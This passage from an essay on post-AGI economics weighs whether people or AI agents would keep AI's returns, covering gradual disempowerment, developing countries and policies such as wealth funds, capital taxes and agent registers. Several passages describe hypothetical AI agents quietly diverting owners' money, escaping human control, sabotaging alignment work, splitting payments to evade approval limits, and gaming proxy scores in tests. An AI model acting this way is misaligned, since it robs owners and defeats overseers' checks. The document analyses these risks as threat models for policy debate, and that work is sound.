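In most models, people's preferences are also fairly stable. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants by force or manipulation, but often they only have to point out a consequence or show her something new. Similarly, an owner might willingly approve every payment her AI adviser suggested. If the adviser had also shaped what she wanted, we could infer little from her consent about who controlled the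 returns.

His third example is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Economists often use it to argue that people will still have work. That argument depends on the better worker having limited time, but an AI system that is short of time can start another copy of itself. Kulveit says that human pay could then fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage without contradicting the theory. At the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, that is less than a tenth of a cent. Restrepo's result that total wages would not fall does not rule this out for an individual worker.

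In the discussion of *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, one critic asked which models fail once some AI systems are consumers. Predictions of very fast growth or a shrinking labour share seem to still hold, which narrows the dispute. Whether AI systems have goals and property may matter little for how much income goes to capital, but it matters a great deal for who gets to spend it.

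Kulveit answered with two examples, Trammell and Patel's essay and *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate. He guessed that the central assumptions of the essay had at most about a one in 100 chance of holding, and those of Acemoglu's paper at most about one in 1,000. Economists could reasonably ask how he arrived at these numbers.

Mowshowitz accepts that an economist can study one part of the problem and hold everything else fixed if she marks her assumptions clearly, but he objects to presenting the result as a forecast. Trammell and Patel do some of both. They are careful about the essay's limits in their introduction, but in the subtitle they call Piketty "probably right about the future". Albrecht addresses only two of their claims, about the labour share and the capital tax. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Albrecht admits that he has no good intuition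 about what will happen across galaxies in a thousand years. He therefore prefers to build from the basics, which Mowshowitz doesn't expect to hold.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, raises a similar doubt in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but remains under human control and property law as people understood it in 2025. AI that escapes control seems more realistic to him. He adds that if AI did bring abundance, people's ideas about property would probably change considerably.

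Great ability may be compatible with obedience. Surgeons and fund managers, for example, serve clients who understand far less than they do. But those clients can turn to other professionals and to courts staffed by people. Whether clients could rely on AI systems in the same way depends mostly on whether the systems are aligned, and some critics of the AI safety argument think that owners of aligned systems would keep the returns.

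### Why would well-advised owners lose control?

Trammell and Patel assume that owners keep control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted under the name Tom, argues for that assumption. Tom is arguing against the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and he first distinguishes delegation from ownership. Competition might force an owner to stop supervising her AI agents, but he sees no reason why it would force her to give them her capital. She could let them make as much money as possible without ever checking on them and still own the money.

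If AI agents earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If they did earn wages, Tom expects competition between copies to push their pay down to their running costs, as with the $2 bookkeeper. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax that income at over 50 per cent.

He then asks who would lose control. He pictures the United States, China, a few leading AI companies and the dozens of people in charge of them. If alignment worked, these people would have truthful AI advisers far cleverer than they are, who would warn them if they were about to lose everything by competing. Few people would need to agree, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking the agreement. At worst, he suggests, they could sit in a bunker while their AI agents fought, and later collect whatever the agents had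 won.

Tom also thinks that people would have time to respond, because disempowerment would be gradual by definition, and that AI could help them understand and resist it. The argument is strongest if agents stay slightly misaligned for a long time, which he doubts. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, could spend years improving alignment, and they would probably succeed if they were reasonably honest. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI systems that deliberately seek power.

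Tom guesses that a world where alignment is solved and all people still lose control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is good news only for some owners, because most people own little capital and have no influence over AI companies. Tom agrees that they could lose nearly all their power.

### If aligned agents earn less

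The argument that owners would keep the returns depends on their AI agents earning as much as any others. Trammell and Patel expect something close to this, because once AI systems do the investing, everyone with the same budget for advice should eventually get equally good advice. If so, agents pursuing their own goals would have no advantage as investors over agents serving owners.

One of Kulveit's co-authors disagreed in his reply to Tom. He expects competition to stop people from using aligned agents, even when developers know how to build them, because of large trade-offs between safety and performance. For instance, an agent that asks for its owner's approval before every large purchase will lose some deals to one that doesn't.

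If AI agents working for people earn slightly lower returns than independent agents with their own goals, the difference could matter a lot over time. Suppose the independent agents already hold 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest everything, while people hold the other 99 per cent and spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year. Suppose also that no wealth passes from people to the independent agents. If people's agents earn g percentage points a year less than the independent ones, the two sides will be equally rich after ln(99)/(0.02 + g/100) years.

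| Yearly return that people give up by using aligned agents | Years until AI wealth equals human wealth |
|---|---|
| None | 230 |
| 1 percentage point | 153 |
| 5 percentage points | 66 |
| 10 percentage points | 38 |

The first row shows that people who live off their wealth lose some of their share even when their agents are as good as the independent ones. If they spent nothing, they would keep their 99 per cent indefinitely. The gap in the last row seems unlikely to last 38 years, because anyone who closed it could sell the improvement to every owner in the world. The calculation also assumes that independent agents already have money, which requires either a change in the law or earlier leakage.

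A different problem, raised in a reply on Kulveit's behalf, is that good advice is useless to people who aren't allowed to act on it. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public. Another reader pointed out that restrictions on investing would exclude AI systems at least as strictly as people. Tom concluded that the restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, which seems more plausible than a transfer to AI.

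A critic also objected to Tom's argument about wages. If competition always reduced income to running costs, the critic said, no company could ever grow. Some companies earn more than their costs because of their size or their networks, and some AI systems might too. Tom accepted that AI wages would probably be above running costs, but thought they might be close. He was more struck by the suggestion that AI systems could make their own consumption hard to distinguish from business spending. For example, a tax on AI wages would not apply to the freight company's stray $8 million.

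Tom tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their models. To keep up with each other, people have to use agents that provide a little value and divert more than 99 per cent of resources to their own aims. Using the agents gives each person an advantage over those who refuse, but makes humanity as a whole worse off. People gradually adopt beliefs that excuse this, and they prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that warn them. Tom found the story coherent but doubted that change on this scale would happen.

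### Could a few owners agree to hold back?

Even a handful of owners might fail to agree, because they would have to divide the gains from cooperating. Kulveit's co-author notes that there is usually no clearly correct way to divide them. Suppose the United States and China could save $10 trillion between them by slowing down, but each insisted on at least $6 trillion. They would not reach a deal, even though an even split would leave each of them $5 trillion better off.

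Some leaders might also give up control knowingly. The co-author imagines a leader who decides to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years and then to let an AI take over his domain and do as it pleases. Every leader who took this bargain would put pressure on the others, including those who cared about the long run, because the others would need power now to have any later.

Agreements could also be difficult to check. Tom described a case against his own view in which one country's AI cannot confirm that another's will keep a promise unless it inspects the other AI's code and training data. The second country refuses the inspection because it cannot verify the inspector. Another reader doubted that truthful advisers would help much, since political leaders regularly choose bad advisers when good ones are available.

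These problems make an agreement less likely but don't rule it out. Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work in August 2026 without a formal deal, but only for weeks. Tom's case requires restraint that lasts for years and survives changes of leadership.

### When every agent does as it is told

Kulveit's main reply to Tom was that they meant different things by alignment. He agrees that the problem goes away if alignment means carrying out what all humanity would want on reflection. But he uses the word in a more modest sense, for an agent that does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks people could still lose control of the economy with agents like that.

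A government's AI systems might serve the state as an institution. Officials would then approve whatever the systems prepared, and no particular person would have much power. The systems might instead serve the president personally, but this would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist it. Tom asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

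People could gradually lose control of private wealth in a similar way. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to trusts and foundations that are committed to spending slowly. Suppose a woman leaves $1 billion to a trust and instructs its AI trustee to reinvest most of the income and spend the rest on calculating the digits of pi. If the fund grows by 15 per cent a year, it will hold about $1.1 trillion after fifty years. No living person receives the money or decides how to use it, even though the trustee has stolen nothing and disobeyed no one. A legislature could still break up the trust, so the outcome again depends on whether people control the state.

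Kulveit gives the British king as an example of ownership without control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from officials who collected customs duties for the Crown in about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but now the government collects them in the king's name and he has almost no say. David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, makes the same comparison on Robert Wiblin's podcast.

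A reader of Tom's notes objected that kings lost power through force or fear of it. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later British kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. On this view, AI systems would have to seize some countries by force before owners elsewhere surrendered. The history supports this objection, but the objection mainly challenges the claim that owners would lose power gradually. It does less to show that they would keep it, because even the kings who gave way out of fear lost power.

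Owners could also be talked out of their power. Tom expects people to keep their influence over culture as long as they have most of the money, because they will decide what to pay for. Kulveit replies that influence does not require money. He claims that anonymous social media accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, have affected what Elon Musk thinks. Tom answers that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. This doesn't fully answer Kulveit's objection, because a company might profit most from producing material that misled its audience.

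### How much attention does the question get?

The loss of human control over the economy is now a recognised topic in machine learning. In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, accepted a version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers argue for a view and don't have to report new results, so acceptance shows only that reviewers thought the argument deserved discussion. Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

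Economists have started to take full automation seriously too. Restrepo wrote his chapter on labour's share of income falling to zero for a volume on transformative AI from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a leading American research organisation.

Even specialists have only recently become interested in the subject. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. He now thinks this might happen and that the results would be "bananas".

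Professional incentives may explain part of the disagreement. An economist who largely agreed with Kulveit called publishing academic papers on transformative AI "a nightmare", because reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors prefer to avoid risk. Small changes to established models are easier to publish, and those models usually don't include AI systems as owners. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a shortage of papers on AI ownership is only weak evidence that economists have considered and rejected the idea.

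Economists and AI safety researchers do talk to each other. Korinek, Kulveit's main example of an economist who avoids these mistakes, lectured at a workshop on what comes after AGI. The organisers published his talk as *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

Researchers have surveyed experts more about when AI will arrive than about who will own its output. Trammell and Patel cite a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the combined answers, the median date for machines that can do all human work is just after 2100, with a 25 per cent chance by 2058. These dates don't measure how many of the researchers expect AI systems to control wealth, since someone who expects automation next year might still expect shareholders to collect all the returns.

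### People who doubt the premise, and people who don't mind

Some economists reject the argument's first step, that AI will greatly change the economy. Acemoglu expects AI to have fairly modest economic effects over the next decade. If he is right, workers will keep earning most of the income, and the question of AI ownership will hardly arise in that time. Mowshowitz grants that Cowen's analysis also makes much more sense if AI changes little.

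Thompson expects people to keep finding work even if AI becomes very capable. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later 1 per cent did, and new, better-paid kinds of work had appeared. He thinks people will always want some things from other people, including art, company and podcasts. He may well be right, but such jobs would not by themselves keep the returns with people. In Restrepo's model, people can keep these jobs while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

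A few writers accept that AI systems might come to own most of the economy but do not think this would necessarily be bad. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that groups often lose relative power as an economy grows. The aristocracy, for example, lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view.

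The comparison omits that the merchants and workers who overtook the aristocrats were people whose lives improved as a result. AI systems might also have lives that can go well or badly. If so, Barnett's argument has some force. Otherwise, AI systems' spending would benefit no one unless people happened to value what it produced. Tom's imagined world includes people who let an AI turn resources into paperclips, saying it isn't their place to judge, even though they see no value in it.

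## What would happen to developing countries?

Whether owners would keep the returns from AI matters most to people who own assets. Most people in poor countries live on what they earn from work, so full automation could end the process that has been making their countries richer, whoever receives the returns.

According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest over about the last 75 years. A rich country can grow only by inventing better technology, while a poor one can import machines and methods that already exist. A seamstress in Dhaka who gets her first electric sewing machine might make ten times as many shirts. Investors gain more by bringing her that machine than by adding one in a country where every worker already has one. Importing technology can still fail, because it also depends on schools and institutions.

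Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this advantage. A sewing robot would yield no higher return in Dhaka than in Ohio, because it wouldn't need a seamstress in either place. They expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to its starting capital per person. A country that started with a fifteenth of a richer country's capital per person would have about a fifteenth of that country's income per person.

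Incomes could still rise quickly. If both countries grew by 10 per cent a year, the poor one would reach its neighbour's present income in about 28 years. At 5 per cent, a good rate for a country catching up today, it would take about 56. But these incomes are averages, and a seamstress with no shares might gain little from the growth.

Poor countries might also attract many of the new factories, because robot factories could be built anywhere, including places with few educated workers. But these factories would pay no wages. The country would get some rent for the land and some tax, and competition from other countries would push the tax down.

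### When robots improve but people still work

Partial automation could widen the gap too. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, models one rich country and one poor one. The rich country produces 15 times as much per person because everything it uses is more productive. Both countries use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", which include AI and any other machinery that replaces labour. Income from robots is initially 4 per cent of the rich country's total. Robots then become twice as productive in both countries.

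Firms use more robots where wages are higher. In the model, the number of robots per worker in the rich country, divided by the number in the poor one, is

(wage in the rich country / wage in the poor country)^σ

where σ measures how easily robots replace workers. Alonso and colleagues report the 39 per cent in the last row of the table. The other results come from solving their equations with their parameters.

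| σ | Robots per worker at the start, rich relative to poor | Long-run rise in output, rich country | Long-run rise in output, poor country | Income gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 times | 4.7% | 4.7% | 15 times |
| 2 | 200 times | 15% | 0.9% | 17 times |
| 3 | 2,800 times | 39% | 0.15% | 21 times |

The poor country doesn't lose output in the long run. It just has so few robots that improving them makes hardly any difference.

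Data on factory robots give some support for a σ above 1. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1 per cent higher wage was correlated with about 1.65 per cent more robots per worker, but countries with high wages differ in many other ways. Robots also spread to middle-income countries faster than the model might suggest. These countries had about 5 per cent of the world's factory robots in 2010 and almost 24 per cent in 2016, though China accounted for much of the increase.

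The years of adjustment could be harder for the poor country than the table shows. When σ is 3, its savers send money abroad, where investing in robots earns a higher return. This shrinks the country's capital stock, and its wages and output fall for a time. But the savers now own some of the rich country's robots, and the income eventually lets the poor country consume more than it produces. A government that stopped capital from leaving would avoid most of the slump but lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

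In this model, a poor country benefits from robots mainly by owning foreign ones. The model treats each country as a single household, but a Bangladeshi industrialist can buy American shares much more easily than a seamstress can.

Alonso and colleagues also consider a version with two goods, in which robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor country specialises in the good that needs more unskilled labour. Better robots make that good cheaper, so the country earns less for what it sells, and its output can fall permanently.

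Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, get a similar result from a simpler formula. World output is Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), and labour receives a fraction 1 − α of it. Suppose the world has two units of capital per unit of labour, and an invention raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by 7 per cent, but labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, so a country that sells only labour loses 11 per cent of its income. If the world had ten units of capital per unit of labour, the same invention would raise that country's income by 5 per cent, because the gain in output would outweigh the smaller share.

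The loss might not last. Korinek and Stiglitz note that better technology encourages investors to build more capital, which can push wages back up unless land or minerals are too scarce.

When the winners and losers live in the same country, its government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system exists for doing this between countries. Alonso and colleagues consider large transfers between countries much less plausible than transfers within one.

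### How much AI capital do poor countries have?

High-income countries have 17 per cent of the world's people but account for 87 per cent of notable AI models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of venture capital funding, according to World Bank figures from December 2025 reported in News Ghana's *World Bank Report Highlights AI Transformation and Growing Digital Divide*. They also host 77 per cent of the capacity in data centres that rent space to several customers. Upper-middle-income countries host 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent, and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. The United States has 200 times as many servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a typical low-income one.

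These figures show where the assets are, but their owners may be elsewhere. A data centre in Lagos might belong to a company in California, and a Brazilian pension fund might own shares in that company. The venture capital figure comes closest to measuring equity, but it too shows where the funding is, not the investors' nationality. Poor countries probably own even less of the AI industry than they host, since foreign companies are likely to own many of the data centres there.

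### Cheap expertise

People can benefit from AI without owning any of it. In August 2026 the World Bank published an optimistic assessment of what AI could do for developing countries. The press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. AI could make workers meaningfully more productive in another 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, almost as many as the 18.7 per cent in rich ones. The foreword to the full report puts the share of jobs at risk at less than a tenth in developing countries and more than a third in rich ones, presumably because it uses a broader measure.

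Some of the clearest benefits come from cheap tools that do one job. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a tutoring system in Ghana that teaches mathematics by text message. Pupils gained nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 each. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of medical images let clinics screen 40 per cent more patients a day for eye problems caused by diabetes. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved small farmers as much as $560 each.

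Other projects have gone less well. A medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended more laboratory tests than made sense in Nigeria. The World Bank also found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or the quality or efficiency of their care. Still, a year of mathematics tutoring costs only $5, so it would be worth buying even if its true effect were a quarter as large as measured.

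Open models could keep AI services cheap, because a clinic could run one without paying the developer. But the World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020. This decline matters less for tasks that small models can do offline on ordinary hardware, such as detecting retinal damage, because they don't require the latest model.

Access is also uneven. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* says that two in three people use AI tools in some high-income countries, compared with around 5 per cent in many low-income ones. It warns that AI could start a new period of rising inequality between countries. Wider access might not be enough to prevent this. In *The Global Impact of AI*, IMF researchers Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) expect rich countries to gain more growth from AI even if poor countries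 become better prepared and get better access to data and technology. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026), also at the IMF, recommend making AI cheaper to learn and use in countries with weaker skills, as well as easier to access.

The World Bank's optimism is compatible with Trammell and Patel's view, because the Bank mostly describes AI that helps people work, while they describe AI that replaces people entirely. An AI tutor that advances a girl's mathematics by a year raises her wages only if employers still want someone who knows mathematics. In the model by Alonso and colleagues, poor countries use few robots because labour is cheap, so their low exposure to automation limits their gains as well as the disruption.

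### Minerals, energy and land

Some developing countries own things that AI needs, including minerals for chips and energy for data centres. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. If world income grew tenfold and natural resources kept their present share of about 5 per cent, the owners of those resources would earn ten times as much from them.

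But foreigners often own the resources. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of South Africa's natural resources are foreign-owned. Resources are also unevenly spread, and a crowded country like Bangladesh has many workers but few minerals to sell.

Korinek and Stiglitz describe two opposite possibilities for resource exporters. If capital fully replaces labour and production still needs natural resources, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of those resources. But AI could also help factories use less of them. An oil exporter that buys its food with oil money might then struggle to feed its people, even though the same technology helped the climate. The prospects of a country with one valuable mineral therefore depend heavily on which kind of technology comes first.

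### If AI systems held the returns

In the models of Alonso and colleagues, Korinek and Stiglitz, and Trammell and Patel, the returns from AI go to people. None of these models covers a world in which AI systems hold the returns, so we can only infer what that would mean for a poor country. The World Bank's foreword advises developing countries to let the rich world worry about whether AI will doom humanity.

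A government could tax a mine or a data centre inside its borders in much the same way whether people or AI systems controlled it, as long as it could seize the site or cut off the power. If shareholders in rich countries held the returns earned abroad, a poor country could at least ask those countries' governments to tax them and share the revenue, but there would be much less revenue to share if AI systems held the returns beyond those governments' reach.

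A country with a scarce resource could bargain with human or AI owners. Suppose its lithium saves buyers $1 billion a year compared with the next-best source. An AI system that needed lithium would have the same reason as a human buyer to pay up to that amount. But if taking the mine by force cost only $300 million a year, the country would need some other protection, such as international law or powerful allies. Human buyers have also taken other countries' resources by force, so human ownership doesn't guarantee a fair price, but human buyers live under governments that other people can pressure.

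A poor country can also appeal to human owners' consciences. Campaigners can persuade voters, and a rich person can give her money away. Whether an appeal to an AI system would work depends on the system's goals. A system that cared about everyone equally might do more for Malawi than human shareholders would, while one that wanted only more computing power would have no reason to help.

Aid could become very generous if people in rich countries kept the returns. Suppose those countries have a combined income of $60 trillion and give 0.3 per cent of it, or $180 billion, in aid. If their income grew tenfold and they still gave 0.3 per cent, aid would reach $1.8 trillion, enough to pay a billion people $1,800 a year each. In the earlier example of relative disempowerment, human spending grew only 2.7-fold in twenty years while AI systems' spending grew much faster. Aid at 0.3 per cent would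 then be about $490 billion. If the price of necessities rose as steeply as in that example, this money would buy less of them than the original $180 billion did.

Migration helps today mainly because the same person can earn much more in a rich country. Alonso and colleagues note that letting unskilled workers move could reduce the divergence in their model. Full automation would weaken this effect. If an hour of work were worth only the computing it saved, as in Restrepo's model, and computing cost about the same everywhere, a bookkeeper would earn little more in Chicago than in Dhaka. She might still gain by moving if Chicago shared its AI income with residents, but then voters there would have a reason to keep her out. If AI systems held the returns, Chicago would have less to share, so moving would help her less.

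Poor countries that had invested abroad would lose money directly. In the IMF model, most of a poor country's long-run benefit comes from owning shares in foreign robots, and those shares would be worth little if AI systems kept the income. A family in rural Malawi with no shares would receive no returns either way, but it would lose indirectly because the people who might have helped it would be much poorer.

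Rich countries would then have a strong reason of their own to prevent that outcome, and poor countries could benefit from their efforts. But poor countries would have little direct influence over the developers, because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

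## Which policies could keep the returns with people?

A policy that spreads wealth among people may do nothing to keep it away from AI agents, and vice versa. If every citizen owned a share of the hypothetical freight company, its profits would reach more people, but its agent could still spend $8 million on a private project. A ban on AI ownership wouldn't recover that money, because the agent owned nothing. If the agent were perfectly honest, the whole $20 million would still belong to the same two hundred shareholders.

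| Policy | What it could prevent | What it wouldn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments, shared ownership and capital taxes | A few people owning nearly everything | Agents diverting money before it reaches shareholders |
| Required human decisions | Owners losing control after they delegate | The position of people who own nothing |
| Registration, ownership limits and taxes on AI-held assets | Agents turning control into wealth of their own | The position of people who own nothing |
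| Verification | Diversion | Who owns the firms |

### Cash, shares or a switch

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways for a government to share out the income from AI and ranks them by how much control citizens get over the capital itself. It does not cover how the government would raise the money.

Suppose the owners of a robot factory in Ohio move it abroad. With a universal basic income, the government taxes firms and pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the factory only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate it, and they lose much of that influence when it leaves. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares in the factory, so it can still vote as a shareholder and collect dividends after the move. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens, who vote and receive dividends without relying on the state. Under the most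 direct form of control, each citizen also owns particular machines and has a switch that can redirect them, shut them down or destroy them.

The ranking is approximate. Trammell and Ho note that a public fund that voted its shares aggressively might give citizens more control than owning shares individually would.

The main argument for going beyond cash is that a basic income depends on the state continuing to support people whose work it no longer needs. Democracy and welfare states may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed skilled workers, who could organise and strike. Citizens with switches to shut off machines could exert similar pressure. But Trammell and Ho think this worry about basic income may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country makes large payments to old and disabled people whose labour it doesn't value highly. This is only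 partly reassuring, because workers support pensions in the expectation of retiring, and it is less clear who would defend payments to everyone once nobody's work was needed.

Even if owning capital is safer than receiving cash, a government could pay cash and let people choose whether to buy shares, a family farm or nothing. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might provide the capital directly. People used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership could also endanger everyone, for instance if the richest owners commanded self-replicating drones, so one person's shares would help protect her neighbours. A large fund might also have access to investments that small savers can't make, and could use its votes more easily than millions of separate shareholders.

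An off switch could restrain an AI agent more directly than a shareholders' vote, provided the agent couldn't disable it. But accidents and sabotage would be a serious problem. If 300 million people had switches on important equipment and one in a million misused theirs each year, there would be 300 harmful shutdowns annually. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the risks are immense and use the idea mainly to show how far control could extend.

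### When shares pay nothing

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a public AI fund on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue would hand over half their shares. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and would pay out 5 per cent a year, or just over $1,000 per person.

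A fund can pay out only the dividends it receives and the money it raises by selling shares, and companies that lose money have no profits to distribute. OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was larger than its revenue. If none of the companies paid dividends, the fund would have to sell 5 per cent of its shares each year, and after about 14 years it would have half of them left. Rising share prices could keep the payments growing, but the public would lose votes each time the fund sold shares. If AI agents kept the companies' surpluses for their own projects, the companies might never pay dividends, and few investors would want the shares.

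Governments can also take money from a fund for other purposes. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, points out that Alaska's payments to residents vary because the state draws on the same fund for its budget. Norway limits its politicians to spending 3 per cent of the country's fund a year. Giving shares to individuals avoids this problem, but people might sell them and have nothing to live on later. A government could restrict sales to prevent that.

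### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Such a tax discourages saving, which would do more damage in an automated economy than it does today because growth would come mainly from building more capital. They still think the tax would be worth it. In such an economy, governments would also no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work and new businesses.

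One proposal is to tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones. An inheritance tax would probably discourage saving less than a tax on money people expect to spend, because people seem to care less about money they leave behind.

If only one country taxes capital, owners can avoid the tax by putting new investment elsewhere, without moving any machines. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. It would take her about a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one if the return is 5 per cent a year, and at most a year if it is 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel add that factories without workers might operate in international waters or in space.

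Larger countries can punish tax havens fairly cheaply today because most havens have small economies. If growth depended only on capital, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the rest of the world and threaten any country that tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel's one hope, which they call tenuous, is that AI will help governments detect and punish violations of agreements.

Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but the tax can't exceed the rent, or nobody would own the land. Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income, so taxing them could raise at most that much.

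Most taxes may fail to reach the money that countries pay for imported AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that pays licence fees to foreign owners of AI. Taxes on company profits, robots and computing largely fail to capture those fees. For example, if a Kenyan bank pays a foreign developer $10 million, the fee reduces the bank's taxable profit, and the computing may take place abroad. A 10 per cent tax on the fee as it leaves Kenya would raise $1 million. Wossnig finds that only a tax of this kind, collected where the customer is, works for such a country. However, the developer might add the tax to its price, especially if competition had already reduced the price to little more than cost.

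Some proposals would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that, of the policies it surveys, this is the least effective at reducing inequality, because the tax falls on software, which is relatively abundant and likely to earn a declining share of income. Governments could tax electricity instead, which is easier to measure, but Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a search engine's electricity counts as AI use if the searches also produce training data. They also warn that companies could move their computing to places with lower taxes.

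### Limiting what AI agents hold

A tax that only people paid could speed up a transfer of wealth to AI agents. In the earlier compounding model, where 1 per cent of human wealth passes to AI agents each year and people consume 2 per cent, AI wealth matches human wealth after about 46 years. If the government took another 2 per cent of human wealth each year and people spent the proceeds, this would happen after about 36 years. Taxing AI wealth at the same rate too would bring the time back to 46 years, and a high enough tax on AI wealth would cap it relative to human wealth, as in the earlier example. Arbel and colleagues suggest that taxes might also discourage AI systems less than they discourage people, who can choose leisure over work.

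But a tax office has to find AI agents before it can collect tax from them. The register of AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would help by listing each company's human owners. It could also show what each agent's digital key allows, such as spending up to $10,000 on one type of asset, in one market, until a certain date. A seller could check the key in milliseconds, and a purchase outside the limits would fail, like a card payment above the credit limit. A legislature could use the same system to stop agents from buying land or power stations.

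Arbel and colleagues propose requiring businesses to check the agents they deal with, much as banks check new customers. A business that didn't check could share liability for any harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to ordinary banking. A narrower version would cover only risky areas such as finance and health care. Putting the duty on businesses makes sense because a court can find a business and seize its assets even if it can't find the agent.

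Some sellers would still try to win customers by asking no questions. If a seller made an extra $1,000 from each unchecked deal and the penalty was $50,000, inspectors would have to catch more than one such deal in 50 to make cheating unprofitable.

Countries could also compete by registering agents on easy terms. An AI-run company in Delaware might trade with firms in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day, so Arbel and colleagues want countries to recognise each other's registers, or at least those that meet minimum standards. They expect other countries to follow if large economies act first. That seems plausible as long as agents need customers in those economies. But a group of automated firms that traded mostly with one another, like Critch's production web, could register in a permissive country and lose little business.

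A complete ban on AI systems owning property would be easiest to enforce for land and registered shares, because an official record names the owner. It would be much harder to enforce for cryptocurrency, and an AI agent could pay someone to be the owner on paper. A country that allowed AI systems to own property might also attract business from one that didn't. Even a perfectly enforced ban would give nothing to people who own no shares.

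Governments could instead require people to make certain decisions in every firm. Delaware already requires human directors, but they can sign whatever an agent prepares. A narrower rule might work better, such as requiring a person to approve any payment above $1 million. The register would reject the payment without that person's key. An agent might split the payment into smaller ones, so the limit would also have to cover each month's total.

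Such a rule would cost firms little because it would apply to few decisions. By the earlier calculation, if it slowed their growth by one percentage point a year, rivals without human approval would need about 220 years to go from 10 per cent of the market to half. Firms that followed the rule would therefore lose market share slowly, though they could still move to countries without it. The bigger danger is that people would approve payments without reading the details.

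### Paying for verification

Registration wouldn't reveal that an agent was misusing computing power it was allowed to use. Owners can look for this themselves, for instance with hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. Pinter extends his model to let owners pay for verification that makes agents care less about their proxy score. Each improvement costs more than the last. Reducing the weight they put on the score to a quarter costs four times as much as reducing it to a half.

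Spending more on verification without changing AI capacity doesn't necessarily make people better off. It raises wages, which offsets part of the gain, and what remains may not cover the cost of the tests. With shared risk, more verification also makes a common loss less likely, and that benefit may or may not be larger than the wage effect.

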